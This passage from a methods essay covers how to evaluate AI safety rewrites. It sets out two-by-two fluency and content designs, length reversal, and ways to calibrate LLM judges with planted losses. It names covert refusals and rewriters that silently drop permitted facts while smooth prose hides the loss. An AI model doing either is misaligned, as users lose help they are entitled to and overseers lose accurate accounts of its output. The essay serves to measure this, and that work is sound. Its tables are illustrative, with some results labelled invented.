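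Entailment models are poor at catching rewrites that overstate a claim. If the original says a disease may be the cause and the rewrite says it is the cause, the rewrite still implies the original, so it passes when the evaluator tests for that implication. Belem and colleagues also tested older trained models that score the certainty of one text at a time. Those models gave nearly everything a high score, so the scores for moderately and highly certain statements barely differed.

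Writing the hedge into the fact itself works better. Fox and colleagues told their extraction model to preserve any uncertainty in the transcript, which exposed places where clinicians' notes had made a tentative statement definite. These accounted for 163 of the 1,733 discrepancies in those notes, such as "i think you've got a little contusion" becoming a firm diagnosis. For a safety rewrite, an evaluator can take each fact that passed its presence check, put the original and rewritten sentences side by side without labels, and ask which is more certain. Facts whose certainty changed are then counted separately, because adding them to the missing facts would hide whether the rewriter drops facts or changes their certainty.

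## Study designs that separate fluency from lost content

A fact list shows what a rewrite lost, but not whether smooth prose made a judge overlook the loss. To find that out, a researcher has to vary content and fluency independently and have the judge score every combination.

### The two-by-two experiment

The most direct test uses four versions of each answer. The permitted content is either intact or partly removed, and the prose is either smooth or rough. Judges score each version for usefulness without knowing how the researcher made it, and no judge scores two versions of the same answer. The table gives illustrative mean scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

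| | Smooth prose | Rough prose | Gain from smooth prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content intact | 4.5 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| Content partly removed | 4.3 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Cost of the loss | 0.2 | 0.8 | |

The same missing facts lowered the judge's score by 0.8 points in rough prose but only 0.2 in smooth prose, so fluency masks the loss. The difference between the two drops, 0.6, which statisticians call the interaction, measures how strong the masking is. Equal drops would mean no masking, though the judge might still reward fluency. Two drops near zero would mean that the judge is insensitive to missing content.

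An ordinary evaluation fills only two of the four cells. If the original is a set of complete but clumsy notes and the rewrite is smooth but incomplete, the original scores 3.9 and the rewrite scores 4.3, which the evaluation counts as an improvement of 0.4.

The upper limit of a rating scale can make fluency seem to mask lost content when it doesn't. If many intact, smooth answers already get a 5, the top score, the scale limits their average, and losing content seems to lower ratings less in smooth prose than it really does. A finer scale helps, as does asking other judges to choose directly between the intact and reduced versions, once in smooth prose and once in rough prose.

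An interaction also takes more data to measure than a simple difference. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and each cell has 100 independent scores, the standard error of the interaction is √(4 × 1/100) = 0.2, so an interaction of 0.6 would be clear. An interaction of 0.3 would need about 400 scores per cell to be equally clear. Making all four versions from the same answers reduces the number of scores needed, because differences between easy and hard questions cancel out.

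A short search of preprints found no study that has run this experiment on safety rewrites. Bei and colleagues grade safety, information preservation and helpfulness separately, but they don't vary fluency. Soumik tested formatting and truncation in separate sets of pairs, so the results can't show whether one changes the effect of the other. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* came closer by comparing weak research ideas in persuasive wording with strong ones in plain wording, but it covers only two of the four combinations of idea strength and wording.

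### Checking that each change did only what it should

The experimenter can start from a list of the facts in the original answer, write a smooth and a rough version that both contain every permitted fact, and then delete the same facts from each. The rough version should be awkward but understandable. If a reader can't work out from it which court keeps the index of eviction suits, it has lost content too.

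*Lost in Translation* (2026) made similar variants of prompts instead of answers, writing the same request at several levels of fluency. It measured surface features such as spelling and capitalization, and an LLM judge scored each text from 1 to 4 on five parts of a rubric for second-language writing: content, organization, vocabulary, language use and mechanics. The content score covers relevance and depth of ideas, so a total of all five would fall when facts were missing. A fluency check for the two-by-two experiment should therefore exclude the content score.

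Fluency can be checked with less effort by measuring how predictable the text is to a language model. In *ContextBench* (2025), five annotators rated the fluency of 80 edited passages, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with predictability. But those passages ranged from incoherent to perfectly natural, and the correlation could be much weaker when the two versions being compared are both readable.

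People or models should also compare each edited text with its source. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), which edited texts to test what language models represent internally, gave two judge models both versions without telling them which was edited or what was supposed to change. The judges reported whether the intended feature had changed, whether the feature meant to stay the same had done so, and whether fluency or other meaning had suffered. They called many unedited informal texts non-fluent, so the study counted a loss of fluency only when a judge had rated the source as fluent.

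The study included placebo edits, such as swapping in synonyms, which should pass every check. One judge accepted 88 to 97 percent of them and the other only 44 to 72 percent. Keeping only the edits that both judges accept is therefore a cautious filter, but it doesn't prove that those edits are right, so a person should still check a random sample. Placebo edits would also be useful in the two-by-two experiment, because they show how much a usefulness score moves when only the wording changes.

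Fluency and content need separate ratings, preferably from separate judges, to avoid a halo effect, in which a judge's opinion of one influences their rating of the other. The LLM judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) rate one criterion at a time for this reason. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tests for the effect in essay scoring by checking whether a judge's ratings on different criteria are still linked after accounting for essay quality and the judge's general severity. It then compares those links with the ones in trained human raters' scores.

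Separate ratings don't solve the whole problem. If smooth prose hides missing facts from someone rating usefulness, it may also hide them from someone rating content. The check would then fail exactly when masking is strong. Presence checks on the individual facts are safer than a general content rating. For an answer with ten permitted facts, the results should look something like this:

| Version | Fluency rating, 1 to 5 | Permitted facts present |
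|---|---|---|
| Intact, smooth | 4.6 | 10 |
| Intact, rough | 2.5 | 10 |
| Reduced, smooth | 4.6 | 6 |
| Reduced, rough | 2.5 | 6 |

If the reduced, rough version scored only 1.9 for fluency, the deletions would have damaged its prose too. Part of the 0.8-point drop would then be due to the clumsier prose, and the experiment would overestimate masking.

Deletions also shorten the text. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* controlled for length by keeping only generated texts within 20 percent of the length of the human text they were compared with. Applying that rule to an intact version and a reduced one might require adding filler. A better approach is to match the lengths of the smooth and rough versions at each level of content, so that the deletions shorten both by about the same amount. If judges penalize shortness equally in smooth and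 rough prose, the penalty adds the same amount to the drop in ratings for each and cancels out of the interaction.

### Showing the original to some raters

The IBM study couldn't isolate the effect of seeing the original because everyone first rated the rewrites without it. A better study would randomly assign who sees the original.

*LLM or Human?* (2026) used random assignment in a similar way. Participants rated research abstracts that a person had written, a model had generated or a model had edited. A random half were told the source of each abstract, and the others had to guess. A study of safety rewrites would instead show a random half of the raters the original answer.

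Each rater can still rate answers both with and without the originals if the second phase uses different answers. In the invented results below, one group starts without the originals and the other starts with them. The researcher also assigns the answers to the two phases at random, so that neither phase has easier ones.

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| A | original hidden, 4.2 | original shown, 3.4 |
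| B | original shown, 3.6 | original hidden, 4.0 |

Group A's scores fall by 0.8 when the originals appear. In group B, the gap between scores with the originals hidden and shown is only 0.4, because scores drift down by 0.2 between phases in both conditions. Averaging the two groups gives an effect of 0.6 for seeing the original, whereas a study with only group A would have given 0.8.

Using new answers in the second phase matters because people remember what they have read. Someone who has already seen an original can't rate its rewrite as an ordinary reader would, even if the original is no longer shown. LLM judges don't have this problem if each judgement starts a new conversation.

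Raters who see the original also need to know which parts the policy required the rewriter to remove. Otherwise they may mark the rewrite down for omitting them. The researcher can blank out those parts in the original, which also avoids showing raters harmful material.

Combining this design with the two-by-two experiment would help explain any masking. Suppose lost content lowers ratings of smooth prose by 0.2 points when the original is hidden and by 0.8 when it is shown, the same drop as in rough prose. Raters would then have overlooked the loss only because they had nothing to compare the text with. If the drop stays at 0.2 when the original is shown, the smooth prose still affects their judgement when they can see the missing facts.

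Different people should check content and rate usefulness, since checking facts draws attention to gaps. *Investigating the Use of LLMs for Evidence Briefings Generation in Software Engineering* (2025) describes a planned study in which researchers read the source paper and rate how faithful a briefing is to it, while a separate group of practitioners rates how understandable and useful the briefings are. The briefings include both model-written and human-written ones, in random order.

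### Reversing which answer is longer

Another way to test a confound is to reverse it and see whether preferences follow. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with length in *JudgmentBench*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate). The researchers prompted it for more or less depth, precision, completeness and other qualities. The better answer was longer in 99.3 percent of comparisons. Practising lawyers chose the better answer 66.9 percent of the time, but they might have been responding to its length.

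Lawyers from the original study then returned for 300 matched comparisons. The excellent answer stayed the same, and the model wrote a new version of the weaker one with a target length of

new length = 2 × (length of excellent answer) − (length of weaker answer).

If the excellent answer had 1,400 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version of the weaker answer would have about 1,800, so it would now be the longer one by the same 400 words. The excellent answer's share of wins fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent.

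A simple model divides the original advantage into a part L linked to length, which changes sign, and a part Q for everything else, which doesn't:

- before the reversal, 50 + Q + L = 70.3
- after the reversal, 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points, so about two thirds of the advantage was linked to length and one third was not. The 95 percent interval for the one-third share is wide, from 6 to 57 percent. The model also assumes that rewriting the weaker answer changed only its length. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the longer version may have contained more useful analysis, in which case some of L is a preference for content.

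In the original comparisons, the better answer did about as well when the length gap was small (64.0 percent) as when it was large (65.7 percent). The lawyers may have cared more about which answer was longer than about how much longer it was.

A study of safety rewrites could switch which version is longer, and do so more cleanly by using a fact list to confirm that the longer version adds no permitted facts. It could also switch which version is more fluent, by making a smooth rewrite rougher and its original smoother. If judges prefer the rewrite only when it is the smoother text, its advantage comes from fluency.

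### Why preferences beat rubrics in a legal test

*JudgmentBench* also has a result that seems to count against fact lists. The lawyers chose between pairs of answers on some tasks and scored each answer against a detailed rubric on others. Their choices matched the intended quality order much better than their rubric scores did.

| | Preferences | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
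| Better answer wins a single comparison | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The first row exaggerates the difference between individual judgements. Each task has only three quality levels to rank, and the correlation pools many lawyers' votes, so votes that are each only modestly better than chance can produce a nearly perfect ranking. The second row better shows how well one lawyer could tell two answers apart.

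The rubrics performed poorly largely because both answers got the same points in about three quarters of single-item comparisons. Experts had written the items for the task, without regard to how the answers would differ. A fact list for a rewrite comes from the original answer, so each deleted fact should change the result for at least one item.

Length also helped the preference judgments, because it was almost perfectly aligned with quality in this test. I would still collect preferences for a rewriter, since they are quick and show what people like overall, but they can't replace a count of the facts the rewriter kept.

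### Calibrating a judge with planted losses

Presence checks on every rewrite can be expensive, so a developer may want a judge that flags rewrites with lost content. The judge will miss some losses and raise some false alarms, so the share of rewrites it flags can differ from the share that lost content. If the developer knows how often the judge makes each kind of error, they can correct the flagged share.

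To measure the judge's detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the developer deletes permitted facts from some texts, leaves others intact, and runs the judge on both. If a fraction x of the real rewrites has a loss, the judge should flag

p = d × x + f × (1 − x)

of them. Solving for x gives

x = (p − f) / (d − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to correct the results of imperfect medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges in the same way.

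The best single-prompt judge that Fox and colleagues tested on clinical notes had a detection rate (d) of 36.9 percent and a false-positive rate (f) of 6.2 percent. If a judge with those rates flags 15 percent of rewrites, the estimated share with a loss is (15 − 6.2) / (36.9 − 6.2), or about 29 percent. In a batch of 1,000 rewrites, about 287 would have a loss. The judge would flag 106 of these and 44 of the other 713, for the observed total of 150.

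The correction fails when the judge is weak. The best of the eight ordinary designs had d = 8.3 percent and f = 6.5 percent, only 1.8 points apart. If this judge flags 7 percent of rewrites, the corrected estimate is 28 percent, but if it flags 8 percent, the estimate rises to 83 percent. With 1,000 rewrites, chance can easily move the flagged share by a point, so no correction can make this judge useful.

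Even with the better judge, the estimate is quite uncertain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for errors in p, d and f. Fox and colleagues measured the rates on 293 notes with an omission and 112 intact ones. With those sample sizes and 1,000 rewrites, the 95 percent interval around the 29 percent estimate runs from roughly 12 to 41 percent. Most of that width comes from the false-alarm rate, so testing more intact texts would narrow it more than judging more rewrites. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten texts of each kind to decide how to divide the rest.

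### Rates that don't transfer

The rates must come from the system under evaluation. On the real notes from commercial scribes, the same judge's rates rose to 85.1 and 44.2 percent. Suppose the judge flagged half of a new batch of such notes. The rates from the experimental notes would imply that 143 percent of the batch had an omission, which is impossible, while the rates from the real notes would imply 14 percent.

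Real texts are harder to label, though. A reviewer may have cleared a note that still lacks something, so the true false-alarm rate could be lower than 44.2 percent. In a related audit by the same team, 27.8 to 96.5 percent of notes had a reportable problem, depending on how strict the standard was. Planted losses therefore have to match what the developer counts as a loss in real rewrites, including how important the missing facts are.

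The judge's rates also depend on its model and prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had judges decide whether answers were correct. More detailed prompts lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1. A developer who changes the model or the prompt has to measure d and f again.

Comparing two rewriters is even riskier, because the judge may detect losses more easily in one than in the other. This will happen if fluency masks losses. Suppose two rewriters each lose facts in 30 percent of answers, and the judge's false-alarm rate is 6 percent for both, but the judge detects 40 percent of the losses in the first rewriter's rough prose and only 20 percent in the second's smooth prose.

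| | Rough rewriter | Smooth rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites with a loss | 30% | 30% |
| Flagged by the judge | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Estimate using d = 40% for both | 30% | 12% |
| Estimate using each rewriter's own d | 30% | 30% |

If the correction uses the same detection rate for every rewriter, the smooth rewriter seems to lose facts less than half as often. Its fluency hides losses, and the correction makes this look like better retention. To avoid this, the developer must plant losses in text from each rewriter and measure a separate detection rate for each.

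Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure in a real comparison of two models on biology questions. The first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw judge scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same detection and false-alarm rates widened that deficit to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at assessing the first model, with a gap between detection and false-alarm rates of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for the second.

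A different correction, PPI++, did better. It starts from a sample that people have labelled by hand and adjusts the result by the judge's scores:

estimate = share with a loss in the labelled sample + λ × (share flagged in the full set − share flagged in the labelled sample).

The weight λ shrinks when the judge is poor, so the estimate relies more on the human labels instead of becoming unstable. In the biology comparison, the estimate put the correct model ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. The method also needs labelled outputs from each model, so evaluating a rewriter requires checking a random sample of its actual rewrites against their fact lists.

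*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) also relied on the untested assumption of stable rates when it used the Rogan–Gladen formula to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. Its judge detected 87.1 percent of similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3.2 percent of the others. But the calibration set contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, so the study had to assume that the same rates applied to them. The paper states this assumption openly.

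### What a report on a rewriter should state

Readers can distinguish retained content from fluency only if the report gives separate figures for each. The table shows what to include, using invented results for 1,300 flagged answers.

| What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Open refusals, covert refusals and genuine rewrites | 250, 50 and 1,000 |
| Permitted facts kept in the genuine rewrites | 90%, against 97% for paraphrases that keep every fact |
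| Genuine rewrites with a loss, after correction | 29% (95% interval 12 to 41%) |
| Required removals that failed | 2% |
| Fluency of originals and rewrites | 3.1 and 4.4 out of 5 |
| Average length of originals and rewrites | 300 and 240 words |
| Usefulness of rewrites, original hidden and shown | 4.1 and 3.5 out of 5 |
| Judge's detection and false-alarm rates | 36.9% of 293 planted losses, 6.2% of 112 intact texts |

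The report should also include the judge's model, version, and prompt, and whether the judge received the original. The fact lists and the rules for grading importance should be public, since a different list can change the retention figure. A random sample of originals and rewrites, with the missing facts marked, would let readers check the numbers against the texts.

Fiedler recommends reporting confidence intervals for the judge's detection and false-alarm rates and saying whether the models being compared shared a calibration. If the two rates are close together, or differ between rewriters, the developer should weaken the claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the best result. For a judge like the one with rates of 8.3 and 6.5 percent, the developer should check a sample by hand and not publish an estimate of lost content based on the judge's flags.
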